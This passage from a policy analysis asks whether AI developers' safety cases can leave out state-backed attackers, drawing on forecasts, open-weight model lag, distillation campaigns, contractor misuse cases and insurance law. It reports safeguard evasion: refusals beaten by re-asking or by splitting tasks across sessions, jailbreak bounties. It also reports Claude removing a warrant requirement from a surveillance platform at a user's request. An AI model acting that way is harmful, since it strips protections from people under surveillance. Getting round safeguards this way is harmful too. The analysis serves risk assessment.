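| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeed in the laboratory | Not separately |
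| Righetti | Epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, caused by lone wolves | 0.15% | 1.0% | No |

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, "human-caused" covers both accidents and deliberate releases, so an outbreak from a state laboratory would count. The institute's summaries of the two surveys do not give separate probabilities for novices, organised groups, states and accidents.

The answers in the second survey still allow a rough guess. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. Suppose that the risk from novices rises in proportion to their success rate, and that the risk from everyone else stays fixed. The figures then fit quite well if novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3 and everyone else for 0.2:

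- at 25% success, 0.2 + (5 × 0.1) = 0.7%
- at 50% success, 0.2 + (10 × 0.1) = 1.2%

On this reading, states, trained scientists, organised groups and accidents cause two-thirds of the risk if novices remain as unskilled as they were in the trial. If novices succeed five times as often, that share falls to less than a third. The calculation is crude, because median forecasts don't necessarily add up this way and a model that helps novices would probably help others too. But it suggests that the forecasters did not consider novices the main danger in 2025, and expected them to become so if models got much better at teaching laboratory skills.

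Experts in the first survey also forecast the effect of safeguards. The median forecast rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if developers prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the scenario concerned non-experts, so it does not show how much of a state program's added risk they would remove.

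Righetti explicitly leaves out states, which makes his estimate easier to interpret. He multiplies the number of people in each group by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplies this expected number of attempts by the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic and by the deaths that would follow. His hypothetical AI system increases the number of people able to engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises less, about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have a general science degree and are less likely to try than biologists with a doctorate.

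His estimate also provides a benchmark for the risk from states. For the same AI system to add as much risk through states as it does through lone wolves in his scenario, it would have to raise the annual chance of an equally deadly release from a state program by almost 0.9 percentage points, or roughly one extra epidemic every 120 years. That seems high because few governments have such programs and all of them have reason to avoid a pandemic. But if safeguards blocked 90% of the risk from lone wolves and none of the risk from states, one extra epidemic from a state program in about 1,200 years would match the remaining risk from lone wolves. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out an increase that small, particularly for accidents.

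## What a frontier model adds for a state that has other means

Developers who leave state programs out of their safety arguments assume that a state gains little from a commercial model. A government can get the same help from its own experts, a model built at home or an open-weight model. It can also copy or steal the commercial model, or wait until something equally good is free. How much the commercial model adds depends on which of these the state would otherwise use.

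### Choosing the comparison

A model's uplift depends on what the developer assumes a state would have without it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a weapons program has a 50% chance of success with its scientists alone, 56% if they also use the best open-weight model, and 57% if they use the newest commercial model instead. The commercial model's uplift is seven percentage points over the scientists alone, but only one point over the open-weight model.

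In the earlier invented example, seven points of uplift would add 1,400 expected deaths a year, and one point would add 200. Even 200 is more than the 80 deaths a year from states that the example's threshold left room for.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should compare it with open-weight models if the state would switch to one. But the developer needs evidence that the state could and would switch.

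| What the state could use instead | What the developer would need to know |
|---|---|
| Its own experts | Whether it has enough of the right specialists |
| A domestic model | Whether that model is good enough at the task |
| An open-weight model | How far it lags in the relevant field, and whether the state can run it |
| A copied or stolen model | Whether the state could get it even without a public release |
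| Waiting | How long an equal model would take to appear, and whether the task can wait |

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

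The gap is probably wider for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

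| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

In October, Epoch AI put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index (*Open-weight models*). The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it doesn't suggest that the gap is still closing either. The US government's CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for them when it came out.

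Using an older model is a disadvantage only if it can't do the job. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who needs only that kind of exploit gains little from a closed model that is six months ahead.

Safeguards on closed models further reduce their advantage over open ones. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a sensitive request about biology or hacking, they block it or pass it to an older Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A state with an ordinary account therefore often has to choose between an older closed model with safeguards and an open model without effective ones.

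Price can also matter if an attacker needs many attempts. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek was the weakest of the three, but a group could run it about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus.

Some state-linked users switch between models or combine them. VAPOR PANDA ran most of its hacking campaign on DeepSeek, and a Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. But the Russian group GTG-20006 used Claude even though capable open-weight models were free to download. It presumably thought Claude was better or more convenient, though its choice doesn't show by how much.

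None of these figures directly measures capability in biology. AISI warns that its results don't cover other capabilities, so a developer can't assume that an open-weight model would help a biological weapons program as much as a closed model from four to seven months earlier.

### Copied and stolen capability

Open-weight models get part of their ability from closed models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes large covert distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese AI companies. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba through networks of fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026, more than 23 million by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

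Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, sought hacking skills in particular. Before it released GLM-5.3, it used public data on software flaws to write hacking challenges, then collected another American company's solutions to them. Zhipu had first tried to copy these skills from Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. It then turned to two models whose safeguards its staff considered weaker, including Claude Opus 4.6.

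These figures come from Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying improved any model. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model.

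A developer may argue that its model adds little because a state could use GLM or Qwen instead. That argument is partly circular if those models are good partly because their makers copied the developer's own. In that case, releasing a model adds risk both by helping the state directly and by improving the alternatives that make this help look small. A comparison with the open-weight models available on release day counts only the direct help.

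Copying also makes it harder to tell which model a state is using. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was using Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Both cases would have looked like states working without American models.

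A state that steals a model's weights gets the newest capabilities immediately and without classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, states that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt. Anthropic does not believe such states are currently prioritising this. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

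### What Mythos 5 can do for experts

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help already well-resourced actors produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Four months later, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

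The two findings are compatible because the CB-2 threshold requires a model to replace scarce, world-class specialists. A model can speed up a team that already has experts and improve its chances of success without replacing any of them. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably do both for teams developing novel biological weapons. A developer that reports only whether its model crossed the threshold would therefore leave out uplift that matters for states.

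Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. All six teams used Mythos 5, and two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any of the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

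Six teams are too few to show that the model makes specialists unnecessary. No comparison group worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate. Nobody tested whether the plans would work. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts also complained that the model made arithmetic errors, produced few new ideas and continued with plans after identifying flaws in them.

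A well-staffed program is better able to catch such mistakes than a novice. In the chemical tests, the model gave more help to people with more expertise, and Anthropic expects it to speed up biologists' work "even (or perhaps especially)" if they are experts. Anthropic judged that its weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to attackers who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up those with existing expertise.

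The evidence on Mythos 5 doesn't establish what a state would gain from it over an open-weight model. The graders compared the plans with work done without any AI, and the control group in the chemical trial had only the internet. The lag studies compare models with each other but don't measure how much any of them helps an expert team. A developer could measure the difference by giving some expert teams its newest model and others the best open-weight one.

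### What weapons teams used Claude for

A model might give a state's program a new capability, let it work faster or on a larger scale, lower its costs, or reduce the number of people who have to know about it. A state may want some of these forms of uplift even if it could already do the work without the model.

Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons. The last column is a judgement based on its descriptions, since Anthropic didn't measure these gains.

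| Project | Link to a state | Claude's role | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket and missiles, northern Yemen | No organisation named | Writing and testing guidance software | Fewer engineers, possibly a new capability |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Probably a defence manufacturer | Drafting a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages | Speed |
| Drone swarm, Russia | Freelancers; claims of state funding unverified | Writing and testing control software | Speed, possibly a new capability |
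| Electronic warfare, China | Researcher linked to military institutes | Building planning software with about 16 modules | Speed and scale |
| Procurement, Russia | Manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers and drafting orders | Lower cost |
| Study of foreign microwave weapons, China | Reports for senior party, military or security officials | Collecting and analysing public information | Scale |

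The Yemeni cell is the best evidence that a frontier model adds more than convenience. Anthropic writes that the cell used Claude "in place of human software engineers", a description it doesn't apply to the other teams. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

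Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. It is also unclear whether the cell could have hired engineers or done the same work with an open-weight model. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so it kept some of what it had gained.

In the four development projects, the teams used Claude on hardware they already had and understood. Guidance software is of little use to someone without a rocket, so in such cases the model helps a group more if it lacks only programmers. Governments are more likely than small groups to have the workshops, materials and test ranges. A developer that measures only how much beginners learn from its model would miss this kind of gain.

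The cases have limited bearing on safety arguments about chemical and biological weapons. Claude is best at software, and a biological program also needs laboratory work that a language model can't do. Anthropic has since added classifiers to block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development, which may make such projects harder to run on Claude.

A model might also help a program stay secret by reducing the number of scientists it needs, and so the number who could defect. Ken Alibek, the first deputy director of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and described how Biopreparat worked. But a program that uses a commercial model gives the developer a chance to read its requests, as happened in all six weapons cases. A state that wants secrecy therefore has a reason to prefer a model it runs on its own machines, even if that model is several months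 behind.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose a new commercial model doubles the speed of all work on a project, and an equally good open-weight model appears four months later. Suppose also, for simplicity, that older models give no help. Compare a hacking campaign that would take 40 days without AI with a weapons program that would take 60 months without it.

| | Hacking campaign | Weapons program |
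|---|---|---|
| Without any model | 40 days | 60 months |
| With the open-weight model, once it appears | 40 days | 32 months |
| With the commercial model from the start | 20 days | 30 months |
| Time saved by having the commercial model first | 20 days (50%) | 2 months (6%) |

If the hackers rely on a flaw that defenders will fix in 30 days, they succeed only with the commercial model, because an equally good model four months later would be too late. Without the commercial model, the weapons program does four months' work at the old speed and the other 56 months' work at double speed, so it finishes in 4 + 28 = 32 months. AI still almost halves the length of the program, and having the commercial model from the start would save only two more months.

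If open-weight models always match the best closed models of four months earlier, a program that relies on them will finish at most four months later than one that always has the newest model, however fast models improve. By then it will have had every tool the other program had, for at least as long. This assumes that companies keep releasing open-weight models, that the lag doesn't grow, and that the lag is no longer in the relevant science than in general capability. Nobody has established the last assumption for biology.

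The assumption that a model would double the speed of a whole weapons program is generous, because a model helps mainly with planning, analysis and software. If these take up a fifth of a five-year program, even completing them instantly would save at most a year. The example also exaggerates the hackers' gain, since they could already use today's open-weight models.

A short delay can still help defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Four months is long enough to install many software updates, but probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new disease.

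Developers can therefore make a better case for leaving out long weapons programs than for leaving out fast cyber campaigns, at least if they judge a release by what it adds to the available alternatives. Tests of Mythos 5 weaken the broader claim that such programs have little to gain from AI. They suggest that expert teams may gain a great deal, even if those teams could get much of the same help elsewhere a few months later.

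### States with weaker alternatives

In its April 2024 arms control compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. It raised concerns about activities in China and Iran but did not conclude that either had such a program. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's biological cases, also included China among the countries with such programs. All four countries have joined the treaty that bans these weapons. These judgements come from an adversary that publishes little of its evidence, and they don't show that any of the programs uses a commercial model.

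China has the strongest alternatives of the four, because its companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no models of that standard but can download the Chinese ones. The largest of these need expensive servers, which are harder to buy under sanctions. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year of those models' release. If that still holds, a state program limited to such hardware would be at most about a year behind the best models.

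Many other governments rely on open-weight models. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models with the strongest cyber skills. It argues that open models may be the only realistic near-term basis for most countries' cyber defences. A government with the servers and staff to run these models for defence could also run them for attack.

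Specialists are harder to replace than models. If generalists with Mythos 5 can match specialists, a state with a large weapons program would mostly gain speed, but a government with money and no experienced weapons scientists could gain a new capability. A developer that considers only the four countries in the State Department's report would overlook such governments.

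## Contractors, proxies and insiders who fit both classes

A government without experienced specialists can hire them, often as consultants or through small companies. These specialists are proxies, non-state parties that act for a state or with its support, and they are hard to place in a safety argument that covers individuals and small groups but leaves out state programs. Several recent cases don't fit the premise that the two classes can be told apart.

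### Contractors who work for governments

The Chinese hacking company i-Soon shows how this worked without AI. Its customers included police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, sales material and staff chats. In March 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against eight of its employees and two police officers. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into systems on official orders, and at other times did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen. They said it charged the agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox.

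i-Soon was a criminal company when it stole a ministry's emails before it had a buyer. It became a state contractor once a police bureau bought them, although its staff, skills and tools were the same.

Anthropic found similar arrangements among Claude users. It judged with medium confidence that one Chinese operation was a contractor with government clients. The operation used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings that described dissidents, activists and ethnic minorities as threats to stability. Some briefings recommended measures that only a government could carry out, which suggests that their readers were officials but doesn't show who employed the writer.

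Another Chinese user tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. Anthropic thought this user was also a contractor, working for state security, but had low confidence in that judgement.

A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and it can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. By headcount, this is the smallest possible attacker, but the product is a national surveillance program. The platform runs in Mali on local AI models, so it could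 keep running after Anthropic banned the subscriber and ended Claude's engineering help.

Two linked Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts between them. Anthropic has high confidence that the units were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and it used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, built a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected social media users' identities. The units shared no code or staff, but both fed data into the same case-management system.

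All these cases concern hacking, surveillance or spying. They show that governments give sensitive work to outsiders, but a government might be more reluctant to use contractors for a biological weapon, because each one is another person who could reveal the program.

### What safeguards can see

A classifier has access to a conversation but not to the contract behind it, so a request to fix a browser extension looks much the same whether it comes from a security agency or a student. In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance software.

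Anthropic also describes an Iranian user who wrote malware to spy on people inside Iran, but doesn't name a sponsor. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions. A developer can learn something about both state and individual attackers from these results, because the refusals didn't depend on who was paying.

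When Anthropic identified a sponsor, it did so afterwards, often because the users had been careless. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. One user in China disclosed that they were an information security officer for the state. Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company. More careful users would leave fewer clues, so the proxies that developers identify are probably the less competent ones.

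An account doesn't reliably correspond to one attacker either. The reseller account that one scientist used for orthopoxvirus research carried tens of thousands of messages for unrelated customers within days. Other attackers used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names. A developer that bans an account for repeated attempts to get past safeguards may therefore lock out an innocent company while the attacker switches to another stolen key.

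### When sophistication no longer identifies the attacker

Anthropic thinks that state-sponsored groups and smaller criminal ones now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. For example, the French-speaking activist who used stolen keys broke into at least 14 of 42 targets while working alone.

Anthropic doesn't apply its own finding consistently. In the same report, it infers "state-grade tradecraft" from the breadth and sophistication of a Chinese user's research on microwave weapons. The user had searched more than a dozen databases and written reports with appendices of about 45 pages. Claude helped produce those reports, so their polish is weaker evidence about the user than it would have been a few years ago. The intended readers, who were senior party, military or security officials, are a better clue.

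The finding is a problem for any attacker class defined by resources. In its Risk Report, Anthropic describes the attackers behind known chemical and biological weapons as "individuals or small groups with limited resources". Developers use a limit like this because money and staff normally restrict what people can do. If a model does some of the work of staff, the same people remain in the class but become more dangerous.

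A fixed budget has the same weakness. Clymer and colleagues gave the novices in their example safety case less than $30,000 to spend. At the price the UK AI Security Institute recorded for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, $30,000 would pay for about 650 attempts at a long simulated network attack. A developer that defines its attackers by budget has to update its tests whenever the same budget buys more.

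Resources are still a better guide in biology, where an attacker needs a laboratory as well as advice. Money still pays for persistence. Anthropic's finding concerns only how skilled an operation looks.

### An insider with a government's means

Some attackers have access to a government's resources but act without its backing. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, acted alone in sending the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence.

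The case against Ivins is open to doubt. The FBI had spent years investigating another former scientist at the laboratory, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him and paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's charge, but that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI's other evidence, including Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before the letters were posted, was circumstantial.

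If the FBI was right, Ivins counts as an individual if attackers are sorted by sponsor, but his skill, equipment and access to anthrax put him with state programs. The earlier tally, which leaves out accidents and covert killings by governments, has six deaths from biological attacks since 1945, all caused by non-state attackers. Five of the six were victims of the anthrax letters, so sorting attackers by the source of their capabilities would raise the state share of deaths from 0% to 83%.

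Anthropic's claim about known weapons covers individuals like Ivins, but the analysis behind it assumes non-experts who need sustained help. An expert who already works with the agent might need only one or two answers.

### Customers whom the classifiers don't restrict

A developer's own customers can include people with similar skills. In February 2026, Anthropic had made 10,000 classifier exemptions available to one life sciences company, and other users held a few hundred. It was also willing to serve its government product without classifiers to any number of authorised users on secret US networks. It noted that millions of people hold the required clearances, but didn't say how many of them used the product.

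Employees of a customer exempt from the classifiers count as individuals, so an argument that covers individuals should cover them. But red-teaming the classifiers provides no evidence about users they don't restrict. The safety argument for these users depends on vetting, monitoring and the customer's own security.

The number of exemptions matters even if vetting is very good. Suppose that one in 20,000 vetted users (an invented figure) would misuse the exemption in a given year. A developer would then expect one case about every 67 years with 300 exempt users, but one about every two years with 10,300. Most cases would probably fall far short of a catastrophe, but Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time.

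Anthropic tightened its exemption process in November 2025. It began exempting particular employees of large organisations instead of the whole organisation, and it added a check on whether the customer's own activities could increase the risk. It also pays outside firms to search the dark web for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt customers. These measures make it harder for an outsider to use a trusted account, but they do less against a trusted scientist who changes sides, or whom an intelligence service recruits after the vetting.

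Anthropic reports that outsiders have already targeted AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs to reach restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal stole several developers' access keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, but all of them failed. A state could use the same methods, or buy access from someone who had succeeded.

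### What happened when insurers excluded state attacks

Insurers have already applied an exclusion for attacks by governments and their agents. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware infected more than 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck. Merck claimed around $1.4 billion under policies that covered "all risks" to its property. Most of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or an agent of either. A consultant for the insurers had concluded with high confidence that the attackers very likely worked for Russia or on its behalf.

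Merck won in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. The two sides disagreed about who was behind the attack, but the trial court had found that it didn't need to settle this. The appeal judges also decided the case on the meaning of the exclusion, which they held required military action (Carrier Management, 2023). They followed the usual rule of reading exclusions narrowly (K&L Gates, *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders*, 2023). At the time of the appeal ruling, nearly five years after Merck sued, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million. The parties settled in January 2024.

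In August 2022, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers to write clearer exclusions for state-backed attacks into their standalone cyber policies. The exclusions had to cover at least losses from attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Each policy also needed a "robust basis" for deciding which state was responsible.

Lloyd's expected clearer wording to reduce disputes. *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) reports that some observers expected more disputes, because it is hard to establish whether a state backed an attack. One set of model clauses gives most weight to the verdict of the government of the country where the affected computers are. But governments can be slow, and they may have diplomatic reasons to accuse someone or keep quiet. The US and British governments took more than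 seven months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya.

Lloyd's was worried about a single attack causing losses for a great many policyholders at once, and the sponsor's identity was also a poor measure of that risk. In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Turk (2024), the market's chief underwriting officer, acknowledged that other attackers can pose this systemic risk and that not every state-backed attack does. He defended the special treatment of states because they may intend to disrupt other countries. By then Lloyd's had sorted its insurers' wordings into seven types. The strictest excludes all state-backed attacks. Others exclude peacetime attacks only if they significantly impair a state, and under one group, this depends partly on whether the state responds with force and whether the damage to infrastructure is broad.

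An AI developer has the same trouble attributing attacks as an insurer, but not the same burden of proof. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it pays if it can't show who was behind an attack. A developer that leaves out state programs can call a contractor a state attacker after a failure without having to prove it, and nobody can check beforehand which class the contractor was in. A rule closer to the insurers' would treat every attacker as covered unless the developer can show that they belong to the excluded class.

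### Defining attackers by effort instead of sponsor

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by defining attackers by what they do. For example, it might claim that its safeguards withstand people with a science degree who spend up to 50 hours trying to get past them. Red-teamers can test that claim without knowing who employs the attackers. The table compares this claim with one that covers individuals and small groups but leaves out states.

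| Attacker | Claim defined by sponsor | Claim defined by effort and skill |
|---|---|---|
| Student who tries a known jailbreak for a day | Covered | Covered |
| Intelligence officer with a science degree who does the same | Excluded | Covered |
| Novice whom a government pays to try for a year | Unclear | Excluded after 50 hours |
| Small contractor with several clients, one of them a government | Unclear | Depends on skill and hours |
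| Scientist at an exempt customer | Covered | Needs a separate claim about vetting |
| State program with a full-time expert team | Excluded | Excluded |

The state-sponsored novice is the most serious problem for a safety claim that excludes attackers based on who sponsors them. Developers count on novices to give up, run out of money or fear arrest, and a government can prevent all three. It could also give a novice a jailbreak that its own specialists found. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Many independent researchers would consider that a lot of money, but an intelligence service could easily pay more.

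In the earlier invented example, the model added 900 expected deaths a year through small groups, and the safeguards blocked 90% of that, leaving 90. Suppose that a third of the 900 came from people with a government's support, and that the safeguards blocked only half of their share but still blocked 90% of the rest. The remaining risk from small groups would then be 60 + 150 = 210 expected deaths a year. With another 30 from organised groups, the total would be 240, which exceeds the developer's threshold of 200, so the argument would fail even if the developer left out every program that a government runs directly.

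The argument can also understate how much the safeguards help. In the same example, the model added 1,000 expected deaths a year through states. If a fifth of these came through careless proxies who tried only known jailbreaks, safeguards built for novices might also prevent 90% of those deaths, or 180 a year. The developer can't count this reduction in its favour because it made no claim about anyone who works for a state.

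To estimate the risk, a developer still needs to consider who the attackers are and who sponsors them, because these affect how many people will try, how long they will keep trying and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. Knowing the sponsor helps the developer estimate how often each level of effort will occur, but the developer can still limit its claim about safeguards to a level that someone has tested.

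Skill and persistence are also harder to measure than the table makes them look. A red-teamer's fifty hours may accomplish more or less than an attacker's, and an attacker can use AI agents to make thousands of attempts without supervising them. A developer that defines a class by effort would have to specify the number of attempts, accounts and automated tools as well as the hours. Any such limit excludes the best-funded state programs and any private group that can match their effort, but still covers a government employee who can't.

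## What deployment decisions do with risk outside the argument

Any definition of the attackers a developer's safeguards should stop will leave some out, and the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. The law or the developer's own policy may require it to weigh the risk from the attackers left out. Even if neither does, the developer may have to weigh that risk because a sensible decision takes account of serious harm from any source.

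### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Its rules on catastrophic misuse are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. A company that signs the code may release a model only after determining that the model's "systemic risks" are acceptable.

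The Code describes these risks mainly by what could happen, not by who would cause it. Every signatory has to assess the risk that its model enables CBRN attacks or accidents. That includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which mostly concerns novices, but also significantly increasing the impact of attacks. A government with a weapons program has already passed most barriers, but a model could still make its weapons deadlier. The entry on cyberattacks has the same two parts and mentions critical infrastructure. Because the Code lists accidents as well as attacks, it also covers a leak from a state laboratory.

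Signatories must also treat the number, capacity and motivation of possible attackers as a potential source of risk. These provisions neither mention nor exclude states, so a signatory that left state programs out of its assessment would need a reason.

In practice, a signatory has some room to leave out state attackers without saying so. Each signatory writes its own risk scenarios, which only have to be "appropriate" in number and detail. Its testers have to be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the attackers in those scenarios, so if every scenario features a student, the testers only have to match a student. The Code says that signatories should resolve doubts about its list of risks in good faith, in light of how likely and severe the harm is, but a regulator would still have to notice the missing scenario.

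The Code is much more specific about attackers when it addresses theft of the model's weights. Each signatory has to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security is meant to stop.

| Attacker | Must the Security Goal include them? | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state outsiders | Yes | Roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, major attack infrastructure and no existing access |
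| Insiders | Yes | People or AI models with access to sensitive resources, including senior managers and infiltrated industrial spies |
| States | Only if they are among the "other expected threat actors" | None |

Whether a state is an expected thief depends partly on how capable the company's models are and will soon be. A company could leave states out for a weak model, but that would be harder to defend for Mythos 5, since Anthropic itself has acknowledged that a determined state might gain access to it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, which fits badly with the Code's definition of an insider. The company says it will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that differ from its own policy, so the policy does not show what it tells European regulators.

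The Code drops the security duties for a model less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little. It has no such blanket exemption from assessing misuse.

Before release, a signatory has to judge each risk and then the overall risk. It must include a safety margin for errors in its assessment and for attackers who get around its safeguards. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report also lists foreseeable conditions that would make the explanation invalid. A developer that relies on state uplift being small should list good evidence of large state uplift as one of those conditions, and would have to update the report if such evidence appeared.

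So the Code comes close to requiring a judgement about excluded attackers, though the judgement need not be precise. A signatory can express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", and it decides for itself what counts as acceptable. The public may see only a summary of the reasoning.

### Marginal and absolute risk in Anthropic's policy

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a stronger reason to keep their promises, but they do little about state attackers if a developer's framework promises nothing about them.

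Anthropic has made its promises more dependent on what other companies do. Before February 2026, it committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

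The Risk Report assesses four threats by both marginal and absolute risk.

| Threat | Who would cause the harm | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | The models themselves | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | People or AI systems that exploit very fast progress | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Very low but not negligible |
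| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Moderately resourced attackers, including expert-backed teams | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Marginal and absolute risk differ in which developers the assessment counts, but both exclude the same attackers. For known weapons, even the absolute rating, which counts models from every company, covers misuse only by small groups.

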